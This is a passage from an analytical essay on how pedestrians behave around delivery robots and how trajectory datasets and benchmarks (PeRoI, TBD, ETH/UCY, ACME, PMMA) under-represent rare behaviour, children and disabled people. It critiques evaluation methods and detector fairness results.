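For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent a week at each of two sites in Seoul, walking alongside delivery robots throughout their working day. They took field notes and interviewed people they met along the routes, but they give no counts. People nearly always gave way, prompted by a car-horn sound or a recorded voice asking them to let the robot pass. Pedestrians touched the robots freely and played with their antennas, and at one site they opened the food compartments of robots waiting outside restaurants. In the busier district, many people walked fast while talking on the phone and did not look down, so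 near collisions with the knee-high robots and last-moment dodges were common.

### Measured proportions of avoiding, ignoring and approaching

The largest attempt to measure how people respond to robots comes from the University of Bonn. In *Pedestrians and Robots*, Agrawal, Ostermann-Myrau and colleagues (2025) recorded people from above at two outdoor sites, a path crossing beside office entrances and an open space on a university campus. Over two weeks they collected 142 hours of data and 18,669 trajectories. A later version of the paper, *PeRoI*, gave the dataset its current name.

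No robot was present for 15,461 of the trajectories. For the rest, the team used the HSR (a service robot with an arm), the MPO700 (an industrial platform) and the Go1 (a four-legged robot). In the moving condition, an operator steered the Go1 around a central spot by remote control.

| Robot | Trajectories | Approached | Avoided | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSR, stationary | 1,090 | 4.4% | 27.2% | 68.4% |
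| MPO700, stationary | 837 | 1.6% | 34.0% | 64.4% |
| Go1, stationary | 1,021 | 7.8% | 26.4% | 65.8% |
| Go1, moving | 260 | 8.0% | 26.1% | 65.9% |

The type of robot made a clear difference, since the stationary Go1 attracted nearly five times the share of people that the MPO700 did. Movement made no detectable difference. The moving Go1 had the highest reported attraction rate, but 8.0% of 260 is about 21 people, far too few to distinguish it from the stationary Go1's 7.8%. It is unclear from the paper whether the percentages cover everyone recorded with a robot present or only those who came near it. If they cover everyone, about 160 people approached a robot.

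Software assigned these labels using a simple geometric rule. It counted a person as attracted if they were within 3 metres of the robot and heading towards it, to within a set angle. It counted a person as avoiding the robot if they were heading elsewhere and had turned away from it by more than a threshold. All other cases were neutral. The software treats every trajectory the same way, which human observers cannot guarantee. But the rule cannot distinguish interest from coincidence, so someone whose office door is directly behind the robot may count as attracted. Someone who steers clear from 10 metres away may also count as neutral. People kept an average distance of between 3.05 and 3.41 metres, at the edge of the zone the rule uses, so it could easily have missed early avoidance.

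The filtering matters more for rare behaviour. Agrawal and colleagues found some trajectories unusable for training because people stood still for long periods, changed direction abruptly or moved unpredictably while on the phone. They therefore removed every path that was shorter than 3.5 metres, was faster than 2.7 metres per second or contained a loop. These rules could exclude a child who runs up to a robot and circles it, both for the speed and for the loop. The filtering is reasonable for training a model of ordinary walking, but the approaches left in the dataset are probably mostly brief detours by people on their way somewhere. In the team's simulator, an attracted pedestrian heads for the robot for five seconds and then resumes the original route, whereas the Pittsburgh family stayed for more than a minute.

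The team also trained a predictor on the data, with separate components for influences such as other pedestrians, obstacles and the robot. Including the robot's influence reduced the average error on their own dataset only slightly, from 0.753 to 0.744 metres, probably because most of the trajectories had no robot in them and most people who passed one did not visibly react.

The only comparable figures from a working sidewalk come from *Navigating Shared Space* (Marohn, 2025), which classified 25 encounters with Serve robots in West Hollywood from video. Eleven people veered, five of them by less than a metre and two by more than three metres. Five slowed or stopped, and nine did not react. Two showed curiosity, for example by taking pictures, but with a sample this small, that count is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 1% to 26%. The categories also conflict, because one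 part of the paper reports no reaction in 36% of people and another reports "neutral" reactions in 64%. Marohn presents the work as preliminary and calls for a larger study.

### Behaviour that exists only because a robot is there

Some behaviours occur only around robots, such as blocking one, lifting it out of a grate, opening its lid or pressing a crossing button for it. Footage of streets without robots contains none of these behaviours, so collecting more of it would not help a model predict them.

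A robot also changes how people move around one another. In Pittsburgh, a woman with two small dogs stopped to photograph a robot. The dogs barked and jumped towards it, so she pulled them close and stepped into the street to give the robot space. A cyclist swerved round her, and two pedestrians behind her slowed down. The encounter would have looked safe from the robot's position because the woman was moving away. If the cyclist had hit her, a search for collisions with robots would not have found the case.

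*Robots Among Us*, a study of delivery robots in shared spaces, notes that people cannot use body language and eye contact to negotiate with a robot as they usually would, which leaves them unsure how it will move next. In *A Service Robot in the Wild* (2024), an analysis of people's movements around a robot, one person stayed in front of the robot for a long time and kept shifting slightly, possibly to test how well it could track them. The study also found that people who had seen the robot move once expected it to react every time, and some thought it was broken when it did not.

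How people behave therefore depends on what the robot does. When the robot in Pittsburgh stopped for the family, the smallest child asked why. Stopping made the robot easier to inspect, and the crowd that gathered kept it from leaving. In the formula for expected harm, p(b) thus depends partly on the robot's design. If engineers change the stopping distance, the sounds or the face on the screen, they also change how often people approach the robot, help it or walk round it. Recordings made with one robot may be a poor guide to behaviour around another, as the gap between the Go1 and the MPO700 suggests, and even a software update can make older recordings less representative.

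### What changes as novelty wears off

People photograph and circle a robot partly because they have not seen one before. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) reviews earlier research on long deployments and reports that engagement falls or changes once the novelty fades. It adds that few studies have followed the same people through repeated encounters. Most have looked at single encounters or pooled data from different people, and pooled data cannot show whether individuals lost interest or different people started coming.

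Many studies cover only people's first reactions to a robot. For example, *Animated Public Furniture as an Interaction Mediator* (2026), which tested robotic benches at one cultural site, acknowledges that its short trial captured first encounters but not longer-term habits. A dataset collected in a robot's first two weeks probably has too many examples of people being curious about it and too few of people ignoring it.

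Indifference is also a risk, because someone who no longer notices robots may walk into one. Cheon and Shin chose places where robots had been running for more than a year, to reduce the influence of novelty. In the busier district, almost nobody stopped to look, and near collisions were frequent. Familiarity may have made people careless, but crowding and phone use could explain their behaviour equally well. In the quieter district, people still stopped to watch. Without observations from the first weeks at either site, nobody can separate the effect of familiarity from that of the place.

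The same study shows that even people familiar with the robot vary in how they treat it. Office workers on their way to lunch tended to treat it as a nuisance and ignore it. On the way back, some patted it and remarked that it was there again, behaviour that a recording made only at noon would miss.

A project in Stockholm may provide the missing comparison over time. *Autonomous Delivery Robots in Dense Urban Environments* (Pelikan, Rudmark and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-year study of Sweden's first delivery robots to operate without a person walking beside them. The researchers follow the robots with video cameras through different seasons in Södermalm, a dense district with narrow sidewalks. Early on, they observed that Christmas tree sellers' stands affected the robots' routes. The project runs until May 2027, according to Drive Sweden's *When delivery robots enter public spaces*,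 and has not yet published counts of behaviour.

Some people will probably always find robots novel. A station or tourist street has new visitors every day, children keep growing old enough to run up to a robot, and a new model may attract attention even from people who ignored the old one.

### Most encounters are uneventful

Dramatic encounters are a small part of what observers see. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) was a field study with a robot that researchers secretly controlled. Much of the time, most passers-by walked past without noticing the robot, and most of those who did notice looked at it without slowing down. The Bonn figures are consistent with this, since about two-thirds of people there neither approached nor avoided the robot.

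Complaints about delivery robots are also rare, at least in Stockholm. VTI (2026), the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute, reported in March that the city had received barely any, and that the only known problem was slight congestion outside a warehouse where the robots park. But only five of the 15 robots in the study were in the City of Stockholm. Someone who steps aside or gets a brief fright is also unlikely to complain, so a lack of complaints mainly shows that few people were seriously annoyed.

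Many encounters are uneventful only because someone other than the robot prevented a problem. The people who squeezed past lampposts in England and a restaurant worker who pulled in a trolley and waited for the robot to pass before putting down a traffic cone all did this without fuss. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti call this accommodation work and stress that accommodating a robot is not the same as accepting it. Accommodation also does not show that the robot could have managed alone. A blind pedestrian or someone carrying a sofa may not be able to make the same adjustment.

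Field studies can measure how narrowly people and robots miss each other. *Observed sidewalk autonomous delivery robot interactions with pedestrians and bicyclists* did this on the campus of Northern Arizona University using post-encroachment time, the time between one party leaving a spot and the other arriving there. A shorter time means the two came closer to colliding. As Weinberg and colleagues summarise the results, many interactions carried a high probability of collision, pedestrians and cyclists changed their paths to avoid one, and the problem was slightly worse for cyclists. Most of these interactions would have seemed uneventful to an observer looking only for contact.

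Even very rare behaviour becomes routine for a large fleet. Serve had 792 robots at work on an average day. If each passed 200 people a day, an assumed figure, something that happens once in 10,000 encounters would happen about 16 times a day across the fleet. None of the sidewalk studies described here was large enough to measure a frequency that low.

### People whom observers miss

The researchers' presence affects the behaviour they record. *A Service Robot in the Wild* found that people kept further from the robot when researchers stood nearby. In Pittsburgh, the observers did not walk behind the robots, so that nobody would associate them with the machines. The teams in England and Seoul followed the robots, which let them see whole journeys but may have made some passers-by more careful.

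The choice of route also affects what observers see. Many of the Pittsburgh trips used wide or quiet sidewalks, and the operator kept the robots in during heavy rain and snow. The observers rarely saw anyone with a visible disability. One was a woman in a wheelchair who stopped with her carer in the middle of a crosswalk to watch a robot, and later gave it the highest score for safety. Her score cannot represent the views of people who found the robots difficult and stayed away.

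Video may still show, at the edge of the frame, someone who crosses the road as soon as a robot comes into view, but it misses people who now take a different street and older people who have stopped going out at delivery times. To detect these absences, researchers would have to count who uses a street before the robots arrive and again afterwards. The observations in Pittsburgh, England, Seoul and West Hollywood all began after the robots had arrived.

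## What pedestrian datasets record and leave out

Field researchers miss people who keep away from robots, and teams that build pedestrian datasets also lose people, often after recording has finished. These teams decide where and when to record, how to meet privacy rules, where to put the sensors, which recorded paths to repair or delete, what to label, and which data to keep for testing. Most of these decisions are reasonable, but they tend to remove unusual behaviour more readily than ordinary walking.

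### From the street to the data file

Many teams record at universities, probably because they work there. *OpenTraj* (Amirian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared ten trajectory datasets, six of which came wholly or partly from a university. Universities have plenty of pedestrians but few small children or older people. *JRDB-Social* (Jahangard, Cai and colleagues, 2024) added age labels to the campus dataset JRDB and found that most of the people in it were young adults, defined as 21 to 40.

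The choice of hour narrows the sample further. TBD, a dataset from a large indoor atrium, was recorded around lunch and dinner to capture more people. That leaves out quiet hours, when someone alone with a robot may treat it differently. Most public data also lacks very dense crowds. *Predicting pedestrian trajectories at different densities* (2023) gives the usual range as 0.1 to 0.4 people per square metre and suggests that tracking individuals in denser crowds is too difficult.

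Consent and privacy rules also affect what datasets show. In a laboratory, researchers can ask everyone for consent, but they then record volunteers who know they are being studied. In public spaces, ethics boards may waive full review. Four boards did so for the dataset that Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *ACME*, which eight teams recorded in five countries. Two of the teams left people's appearance unaltered, three blurred faces, and three masked whole bodies. The dataset includes outlines and joint positions for the masked people, but a detector cannot learn from these what a face or a child's clothing looks like. One of the three sites with full masking is Miraikan, a science museum in Tokyo, which is the only ACME site that is not a campus and probably the best place in the dataset to find children.

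The position of the sensors determines which details a dataset keeps. An overhead camera gives nearly complete paths, but most trajectory datasets then reduce each person to a moving point. If a man crouches to pick up a glove, the point stops. A camera on a robot can show his posture, but other people often block its view. *EgoTraj-Bench* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2025) paired the two views using the TBD dataset and marked 37% of the positions from the robot's side as invalid. It also tested predictors on a simulated robot's view of older overhead recordings. Their average error was 0.67 metres, compared with about 0.20 metres with clean overhead paths.

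The robot also affects how the recorded pedestrians behave. For TBD, a researcher pushed a rolling suitcase with a computer and batteries hidden inside and cameras mounted on the handle. Wang, Sato and colleagues (2023) explain in *TBD Pedestrian Data Collection* that they wanted to avoid reactions from curious people, who may block a robot on purpose, and cite the study of children in the Osaka mall. They expect such curiosity to fade in the long term. This setup suits a study of how people treat an inconspicuous machine, but it excludes the blocking and circling that field researchers saw around delivery robots.

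Software then links detections into paths. In TBD it tracked 95.1% of people correctly, and a human labeller repaired most of the rest. The most common repair was to join two pieces of one person's path, and another was to undo an identity swap after one person partly hid another. Swaps can hide unusual behaviour, because two people who meet and both turn back look much like two people who walk past each other. An expert took about 30 hours to check 10,300 paths, or roughly ten seconds per path. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the labeller can miss errors in the long tracks of seated or standing people.

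Cleaning removes more people. ACME discards overhead paths shorter than 3.2 seconds, so someone walking at 1.3 metres per second must be recorded for 4.2 metres to be kept, while a child running at 3 metres per second must be recorded for 9.6 metres. *EgoTraj-Bench* treats a position as invalid if the estimated speed reaches 2 metres per second, which is often a tracking error but may also be a person running. *Deep Context Maps* (2019) drops people whose paths are incomplete within its time window, and *OpenTraj* filters out path segments in which someone covers less than a metre in 4.8 seconds. The Bonn team that recorded PeRoI also removed loops. Many teams smooth the remaining paths, which rounds off sharp turns. Da Silva Martins and colleagues observe that methods for cleaning tracks before prediction typically treat tracking errors as a nuisance to remove. Such methods may also remove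 real abrupt movements.

Researchers can easily search a dataset only for things that someone has labelled. ACME's twelve tags for robot runs describe the setting or the crowd, such as a blind corner, a queue or oncoming pedestrians. None describes a person who runs, kneels or turns back. Jahangard and colleagues label 20 kinds of interaction between people in JRDB. Walking, standing, sitting and talking together are common, while shaking hands and pointing at something together are rare.

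Finally, the team divides the data into training and test parts. Researchers usually cut each path into overlapping eight-second windows, so a single sharp turn can appear in up to 20 of them. If they assign windows at random, near-copies of that turn end up in both parts, and the model appears to handle the turn because it was trained on almost the same data. *EgoTraj-Bench* avoids this by splitting the recordings in order of time. However, a behaviour that happened only once then falls in just one part, so the model cannot be both trained and tested on it.

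Some benchmarks also select which paths to include. *Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds* (2020) introduces TrajNet++, which consists mainly of paths that bend because of other people nearby. A man who turns back for a dropped glove belongs in a separate category, for paths that bend without any interaction, so the benchmark would contain few paths like his.

### ETH and UCY, the old standard test

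For more than a decade, most researchers tested trajectory predictors on two small sets of overhead recordings. ETH, from 2009, covers a university entrance and a street outside a hotel in Zurich. UCY, from 2007, covers a university campus and a street with a Zara shop. Researchers usually treat them as five scenes, training on four and testing on the fifth to measure how well a model predicts paths in an unfamiliar place. The model receives 3.2 seconds of a person's path and predicts the next 4.8 seconds.

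The size of this benchmark depends on how researchers prepare it. Wang and colleagues list 41.5 minutes and 1,436 paths, while Amirian and colleagues list 54.5 minutes and 2,206 people. *MGF* (2024) found that studies also use different sampling rates, splits and preprocessing, so their published scores are not always comparable.

The behaviour in the recordings is fairly uniform. Amirian and colleagues measured path efficiency, which is the straight-line distance between a path's two ends divided by the distance walked. A person who walks three metres, turns and walks two metres back ends up one metre from the start after walking five, so their path efficiency is 20%. Almost all the values in the datasets they compared were above 90%, and paths in ETH and UCY tended to be even straighter than the others. People in ETH and in the Zara street also varied their speed relatively little.

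### The constant-velocity result

By 2019, researchers had built increasingly elaborate neural networks for the ETH and UCY datasets, with components for a person's past movement and for the people nearby. That year, *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, by Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, compared several of these networks with a constant-velocity model, which used only a person's last two positions.

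The constant-velocity model had the lowest average error among models that make a single prediction, at 0.39 metres from the true positions, compared with 0.44 and 0.45 metres for two leading networks. Other networks produce 20 guesses, and researchers score only the one closest to what happened. For a fair comparison, the team made 20 guesses with the constant-velocity model by adding random changes of direction. This version had an average error of 0.28 metres, compared with 0.32 metres for the better of two such networks, although that network did better in three of the five scenes.

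One explanation is that the networks were poorly trained. In the hotel scene, most people walked at right angles to the main direction in the other four scenes. A basic network that had learned the direction from those four had an error of 1.59 metres in the hotel scene. When the team gave it relative movements instead of absolute positions and randomly rotated the training paths, the error fell to 0.30 metres. Its average error across all five scenes fell from 0.74 to 0.42 metres, so much of the gap came from a flaw in training. But even the corrected networks only came close to the constant-velocity model's accuracy.

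The other explanation is that the recordings contain little for a network to learn. The corrected networks did no worse when given only a person's latest movement instead of the full history. Giving them the actual future paths of that person's neighbours did not help. If people had often swerved around one another, those paths should have helped, unless the networks were unable to use them. The straight paths that Amirian and colleagues later measured support this explanation.

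This result does not show that the constant-velocity model is safe. In a scene that Schöller and colleagues illustrate, the model's worst prediction was for a pedestrian who made a sudden, sharp turn. An average over pedestrians who mostly walk straight hides such errors.

Newer networks clearly beat the constant-velocity model when researchers score only the best of 20 predictions, but a robot has to act before it knows which prediction is right. *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving* (Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp, 2023) tested five networks with one prediction per person, and none beat constant velocity. The best network had an average error of 0.555 metres, compared with 0.52 for constant velocity. In one example, every model failed to anticipate a person changing between standing and walking.

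Rasouli (2023), in *A Novel Benchmarking Paradigm and a Scale- and Motion-Aware Model*, sorted the samples in PIE, a dataset of six hours of driving video, by what the pedestrian did. Only about 2% of test samples showed a standing person start to walk, and about 3% showed a walker stop. After adjusting for a person's size in the image, the best existing model's error was 2.4 times as high for people starting to walk as for people who kept walking. A standing person's past movement doesn't indicate that they are about to start walking. Samples of people starting to walk account for only about 6% of the model's total error, so a developer trying to reduce average error has little reason to concentrate on them.

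### TBD: the same models do better and worse

Carnegie Mellon University's *TBD Pedestrian Dataset* was an attempt to record more varied behaviour. It shows people stopping to look at their phones, a tour group of 14, and walkers who change their destination several times. In some sessions, people set up tables and invited passers-by over, which gave walkers a reason to change course. The dataset's larger set contains 626 minutes of recordings and 10,300 paths, and a suitcase-shaped robot is present for 213 of those minutes.

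To test whether TBD goes beyond ETH and UCY, Wang and colleagues took three predictors trained on the older recordings and ran them on the TBD sessions with the most varied behaviour. They calculated the average error for everyone, and then only for people who moved at least one metre during the prediction window.

| Predictor | ETH/UCY, everyone | TBD, everyone | ETH/UCY, moving people | TBD, moving people |
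|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-GAN | 0.48 m | 0.36 m | 0.59 m | 0.64 m |
| Trajectron++ | 0.27 m | 0.16 m | 0.35 m | 0.43 m |
| AgentFormer | 0.23 m | 0.15 m | 0.25 m | 0.30 m |

All three models did better on TBD than on ETH and UCY when the average included everyone, but worse when it included only moving people. This is because TBD has many more people who sit or stand, and a prediction that they will stay put is rarely far wrong. If Trajectron++ is off by 0.43 metres for each of 37 moving people and makes no error for 63 stationary people, its average error over all 100 is 0.16 metres. With 77 moving people and an error of 0.35 metres for each, as in ETH and UCY, the average is 0.27 metres. The larger share of stationary people in TBD lowers the average enough to hide the larger error for moving people.

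The same arithmetic puts a limit on how many people were moving. Let q be the share of moving people, m their average error and s the average error for everyone else. The overall average is then

e = q × m + (1 − q) × s

Because s cannot be negative, q can be at most e/m. For Trajectron++ on TBD, this is 0.16/0.43, or 37%, so at least 63% of the test cases involved people who hardly moved.

Neither average is sufficient for a robot. The average over everyone depends partly on how many people are sitting down. The average over moving people is a better test of path prediction, but the one-metre threshold excludes some of the people who matter most. A man walking at 1.3 metres per second who stops within 0.7 seconds covers less than a metre, so he counts as static. A constant-velocity model would predict that he ends the window more than five metres ahead of where he stopped. A separate score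 for people who change what they are doing would capture this case.

Wang and colleagues conclude that moving people in TBD behave more diversely than those in ETH and UCY. This is plausible, but they tested the most varied sessions, so the result may not hold for the whole dataset. The TBD tracks are also noisier, with an average acceleration (the team's measure of noise) of 0.55 m/s², compared with 0.19 m/s² for ETH. The team attributes much of this to seated people, but noise in the paths of walkers would also make prediction harder.

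### ACME: eight sites in five countries

ACME, which appeared in July 2026, is much larger. It contains 29.35 hours of data from robots and 43.5 hours of overhead tracking, with about 72,000 human paths. The sites are in Singapore, Japan, the United States, Spain and Germany. Most of the robots are four-legged or wheeled. At three sites, a person walked with a suitcase robot like the one in TBD.

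The teams looked for crowded hours and awkward places such as blind corners and narrow corridors. The operator chose a destination before each run, so most runs are short and purposeful. At five sites, the operators steered by remote control and stayed as far away as they safely could, so that people would think the robot was driving itself. At four sites, the team recorded when the robot or its operator said something like "excuse me".

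The data are unevenly spread across the sites. Singapore and the Tokyo museum supply 74% of the human paths. The Spanish team had no overhead camera, so the overhead data cover only the other four countries. Still, the recordings capture a cultural difference that a single site could not. People tended to pass one another on the right in Germany and the United States and on the left in Singapore and Japan, though less clearly in narrow corridors.

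### Measuring variety

Marpally and colleagues measure the breadth of the robot data by how crowded and constrained each scene is. For each image, they count the people and estimate how much of the image those people fill and how much free ground remains. They also had a standard planner try to reach a point five metres further along the human operator's route. The planner failed about twice as often per minute on this data as on SCAND, the next most difficult of the three datasets they compared. It failed mainly because someone was standing on the target point, so the test measures crowding more than unusual behaviour.

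Another test gave a less clear result. Two models that steer from camera images made larger errors on ACME than on SCAND, but they had been trained partly on SCAND. ACME was about as difficult for them as MuSoHu, an existing dataset that people recorded while walking with sensors. One model had a final error of 0.83 metres on MuSoHu and 0.85 on ACME, while the other did slightly worse on MuSoHu than on ACME.

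For the overhead data, Marpally and colleagues compare how much speed and the distance between people vary. The standard deviation of speed in ACME is 0.75 metres per second, the highest of the datasets they compared. But ordinary behaviour can produce a figure this high. If half the people in a recording stand still and the other half walk steadily at 1.5 metres per second, the standard deviation is exactly 0.75, even though nobody runs, stumbles or turns back. The team did not measure how sharply paths curve, which would have been more informative about turning, because the result depends heavily on how people who stand still are treated.

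Amirian and colleagues offer a more direct measure of how uncertain the next few seconds are. They compare the start of a path with similar starts in the same dataset and look at how widely the continuations differ. In symbols, the measure is the conditional entropy

H(x) = −E[log p(y | x)]

where x is the observed part of a path and y is what follows. It is low if nearly everyone who starts in the same way continues in the same way, and high at a place where people head off in many directions. *Quantifying the Complexity of Standard Benchmarking Datasets for Long-Term Human Trajectory Prediction* (2020) uses a different entropy-based method and ranks three recordings that both studies cover in the same order.

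Entropy is useful for comparing datasets but poor at finding rare behaviour. The entropy score H(x) depends only on how a path begins, so a pedestrian who walks normally and then turns back gets the same score as everyone who began the same way and kept going. One such pedestrian among a thousand barely changes that score.

### How predictors performed on ACME

Marpally and colleagues trained five predictors on the old ETH and UCY recordings, then tested them on those recordings and on ACME. All five did worse on ACME. The newest, MoFlow, had an average error of 0.21 metres on ETH and UCY and 0.31 metres on ACME, counting only the best of 20 predictions. For people in ACME who moved faster than 0.5 metres per second on average, the error was 0.54 metres.

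The last figure has no proper counterpart, because the team did not apply the same filter to ETH and UCY. Some of the rise from 0.31 to 0.54 metres comes from leaving out people who were easy to predict. In the TBD study, restricting the test to moving people raised AgentFormer's error on ETH and UCY only from 0.23 to 0.25 metres, which suggests that a filter might change the older scores only slightly. On ACME, its error for moving people was 0.54 metres. The two studies define moving people differently, but that is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

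The models therefore transferred poorly to ACME. The cause is less certain, because the places, walking customs and tracking equipment all differed from those in the training data. Errors can increase even when a person walks normally through an unfamiliar atrium. To separate these causes, researchers could train on some ACME sites, test on another, and report errors separately for people who keep walking, stop, start and turn.

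### How broad ACME really is

Seven of ACME's eight sites are university campuses. The eighth, a museum, is larger than the others, so campuses account for only about 72% of the overhead hours and 74% of the robot hours. Adding campuses in other countries increases the variety of buildings, customs and crowd density, but probably also adds many more students. It is less useful for a robot that has to work outside a primary school, in a supermarket or on a station platform.

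People also operated all the robots. At the three suitcase sites, which supply 36% of the robot hours, pedestrians mainly reacted to the person holding the handle, as Marpally and colleagues acknowledge. At the other five, people may have believed the robot was autonomous. But a skilled operator slows down early and seldom stops for no reason, so the recordings probably contain few examples of people reacting to a robot that brakes at a floor marking or starts moving just as they step round it.

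The instructions also required operators to mark a run for removal if a pedestrian came up to talk to them or if the robot malfunctioned. Removing these runs makes sense when the aim is to teach a robot good driving, but a robot in service still has to deal with people who interrupt it. In some of the Bonn runs, by contrast, the robot deliberately engaged pedestrians to get a reaction. The team tagged those runs so that researchers can study them separately.

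The table compares ACME with the older recordings and with JRDB, which a team recorded using a remote-controlled robot.

| Dataset | Place | Hours | Who is present | Robot present | Behaviour labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH and UCY | University sites and city streets | 0.7 to 0.9 | Passers-by, mostly walking | No | None, only positions |
| TBD, larger set | One indoor atrium | 10.4 | Lunch and dinner crowds, many sitting or standing | Hand-pushed suitcase for 3.6 hours | None, only positions |
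| JRDB with JRDB-Social | One campus, indoors and outdoors | 1.1 | Mostly young adults | Yes, remote-controlled | Actions, groups and 20 kinds of interaction |
| ACME | Seven campuses and a science museum | 29.4 from robots, 43.5 overhead | Campus users and museum visitors | Yes, human-operated | Setting and crowd movement, but no individual actions |

ACME has about 27 times as many robot hours as JRDB, but JRDB is more useful for finding a particular action or age group. ACME's overhead data records each path as an identity number, a starting frame and a list of positions. Nobody can use those files alone to count wheelchair users or check whether a predictor does worse for them, which is why other researchers have built separate datasets of disabled people.

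## Tests on children, disabled people and users of mobility aids

Behaviour that is rare in a dataset can be routine for a particular person. A man may walk with a cane on every trip, and a blind woman may explore every kerb with her cane before she crosses. If a robot handles one of these behaviours badly, the same few people are at risk each time they go out.

The earlier formula for expected harm averages over everyone. For a single person i, the harm expected in a year is

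H_i = n_i × Σ p_i(b) × f(b) × s(b)

where n_i is the number of robots the person meets and p_i(b) is how often that person behaves in way b. The chance of failure, f(b), and its severity, s(b), are as before. For the man with the cane, p_i(b) for walking with a cane is close to 1, however small the figure for the whole street.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot fails to give way in 1 of every 10,000 encounters with most people, but in 1 of every 20 with someone who propels a wheelchair backwards. If one encounter in 10,000 involves such a person, the overall failure rate rises only from 1 to 1.05 per 10,000. But someone who moves that way and meets four robots a day would experience 73 failures a year, while other pedestrians who met as many robots would each experience about one every seven years.

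### The woman who rolls backwards

Disability advocates often repeat a real example of this kind. In *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a brief for the Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund (DREDF), Ian Moura describes a researcher who tested a driving model on images of a friend who propels her wheelchair backwards with her feet and legs. The model did not recognise her as a person and indicated that the car should continue through the intersection, where it would have hit her. Moura calls this evidence anecdotal. DREDF repeated the example to Congress in March 2023. The Disability Visibility Project's *Robotaxis Won't Get Us There* (2023) quotes a passage from that testimony, which does not include the caveat.

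The researcher appears to be Jutta Treviranus of OCAD University in Toronto, whose October 2018 essay *Sidewalk Toronto and Why Smarter Is Not Better* is among Moura's references. *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, Basson and colleagues, 2019), which Treviranus co-wrote, reports on a workshop held that same month with 40 disability advocates, disabled people and AI specialists. An unnamed participant described a friend who moves around in this way. The passage says cars must be able to recognise such people, but it does not mention a test.

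The evidence for a sequel to the story is even weaker. According to 1cademy's *Disability as an AI Outlier*, an unsigned study note, the researcher tried later models that developers had trained to recognise people in wheelchairs. These models would also have run her friend over, with "greater confidence", because they predicted that wheelchair users would always move forwards.

None of these accounts includes the name of a model or its developer, the number of images the researcher used, or the method of measuring confidence. They also lack results from the same models for a wheelchair user moving forwards, so nobody can tell whether the problem was the direction of travel or the wheelchair itself. The example is good evidence that some people move in ways engineers may not expect, but weak evidence about how any driving system performs.

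### Missing a person and misjudging their path

The two versions of the story also describe different failures. In Moura's version, the model does not recognise the woman as a person, while in the study note, the later models recognise the wheelchair but predict that it will go the other way.

If the detector picks her up but the predictor projects her path in the direction she is facing, then at 1 metre per second backwards she would be four metres from her predicted position after two seconds. A constant-velocity model would avoid this error because it does not use the direction she is facing.

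Adding data can therefore fix a failure of detection and worsen a failure of prediction. A thousand more images of wheelchair users should help a detector find them. But if all of those people are moving forwards, a predictor that relies on appearance is likely to predict forward movement more strongly for the next wheelchair user. This makes the reported retest plausible, though nobody has documented it.

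The collision between a Serve robot and a mobility scooter in West Hollywood was probably closer to the second failure, since Serve blamed the system that predicts pedestrians' intentions.

A robot can also endanger someone while standing still. In an essay on the National Center on Disability and Journalism's site, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair describes crossing Forbes Avenue towards a Starship robot. The robot was on the kerb ramp and did not move as the walk signal ended. She was stuck in the road when the traffic light turned green, and had to squeeze past the robot onto the sidewalk. The robot may have detected her and stopped because of her. The problem was that it had stopped on the ramp she needed, which a test of its detector would not have revealed.

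### Do detectors miss children more often?

The simplest fairness test of a detector compares its miss rate, the share of people it fails to detect, across groups. Algorithmic Justice League's *AI and Transportation* lists two tests of pedestrian detection. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, a 2019 paper by researchers at Georgia Tech, found that performance differed with people's skin type. The newer *Bias Behind the Wheel*, by researchers in China, London and Singapore, found that detection is sometimes worse depending on a pedestrian's age or gender. The League's summary gives no miss rates, so it is evidence that an age gap exists but can't be used to estimate its size.

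Detectors that miss children more often than adults probably do so partly because children are shorter. At the same distance, a child 1.1 metres tall appears about 65% as tall in the image as a 1.7-metre adult, so a child 20 metres away appears about as tall as an adult 31 metres away. Testers can check whether a detector also has trouble with children's proportions or clothing by comparing children and adults who appear the same height in the image. For safety, the comparison at equal distance matters more, because a robot needs as much room to stop for a child as for an adult.

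In *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset*, Sharma, Hade and Tian (2022) collected 2,000 public-domain images from the internet, marked 5,932 people in them, and sorted the people into four groups. They then trained five detectors on part of the set and tested them on 196 images.

Their measure was average precision, which combines the share of people the detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A detection counts as correct only if the box and the label are both right. The scores below are for YOLOX, the detector with the best overall result on the stricter of their two measures.

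| Group | People marked in the whole dataset | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people of any age | 942 | 68.0% |
| Children without a visible disability | 1,646 | 56.4% |
| Older people without a visible disability | 815 | 52.4% |
| Everyone else | 2,529 | 47.8% |

On these figures, the detector did better with children and disabled people than with everyone else. This is consistent with a higher miss rate for children on the street, because Sharma and colleagues had trained the detectors on many examples of each group and left people who were too small to classify unmarked. Leaving out small, distant children makes the test easier, since they are the children a detector is most likely to miss.

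The labels also affect the scores. The first author judged age by eye and labelled anyone who looked 50 or older "elderly". If a detector finds a 55-year-old but labels her a non-vulnerable adult, this counts as an error, even though a robot would still have avoided her. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this ambiguity explains the low scores for older people. They also found that all five detectors did badly on dark images and often missed pedestrians of every group.

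### PMMA: wheelchairs, walkers and canes

The group of disabled people in that dataset includes users of wheelchairs, scooters, walkers, crutches and canes. *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) separates several of these types of user and reports very different results. The researchers mounted a camera four metres up in a car park at Polytechnique Montréal and filmed for a total of 35 minutes over three sessions on one day. They marked the people in about 28,000 images and assigned each person to one of nine categories.

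In the staged scenes, volunteer graduate students, none of whom uses a mobility aid in daily life, took turns with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes inside an area marked by traffic cones. Liu and colleagues trained seven detectors on some of the images and tested them on others. The table gives average precision for seven of the nine categories.

| Category | YOLOX | Best of the seven detectors |
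|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair user and the person pushing, as a group | 74.4% | 74.4% |
| Wheelchair user alone | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| Person resting with a walker | 53.9% | 53.9% |
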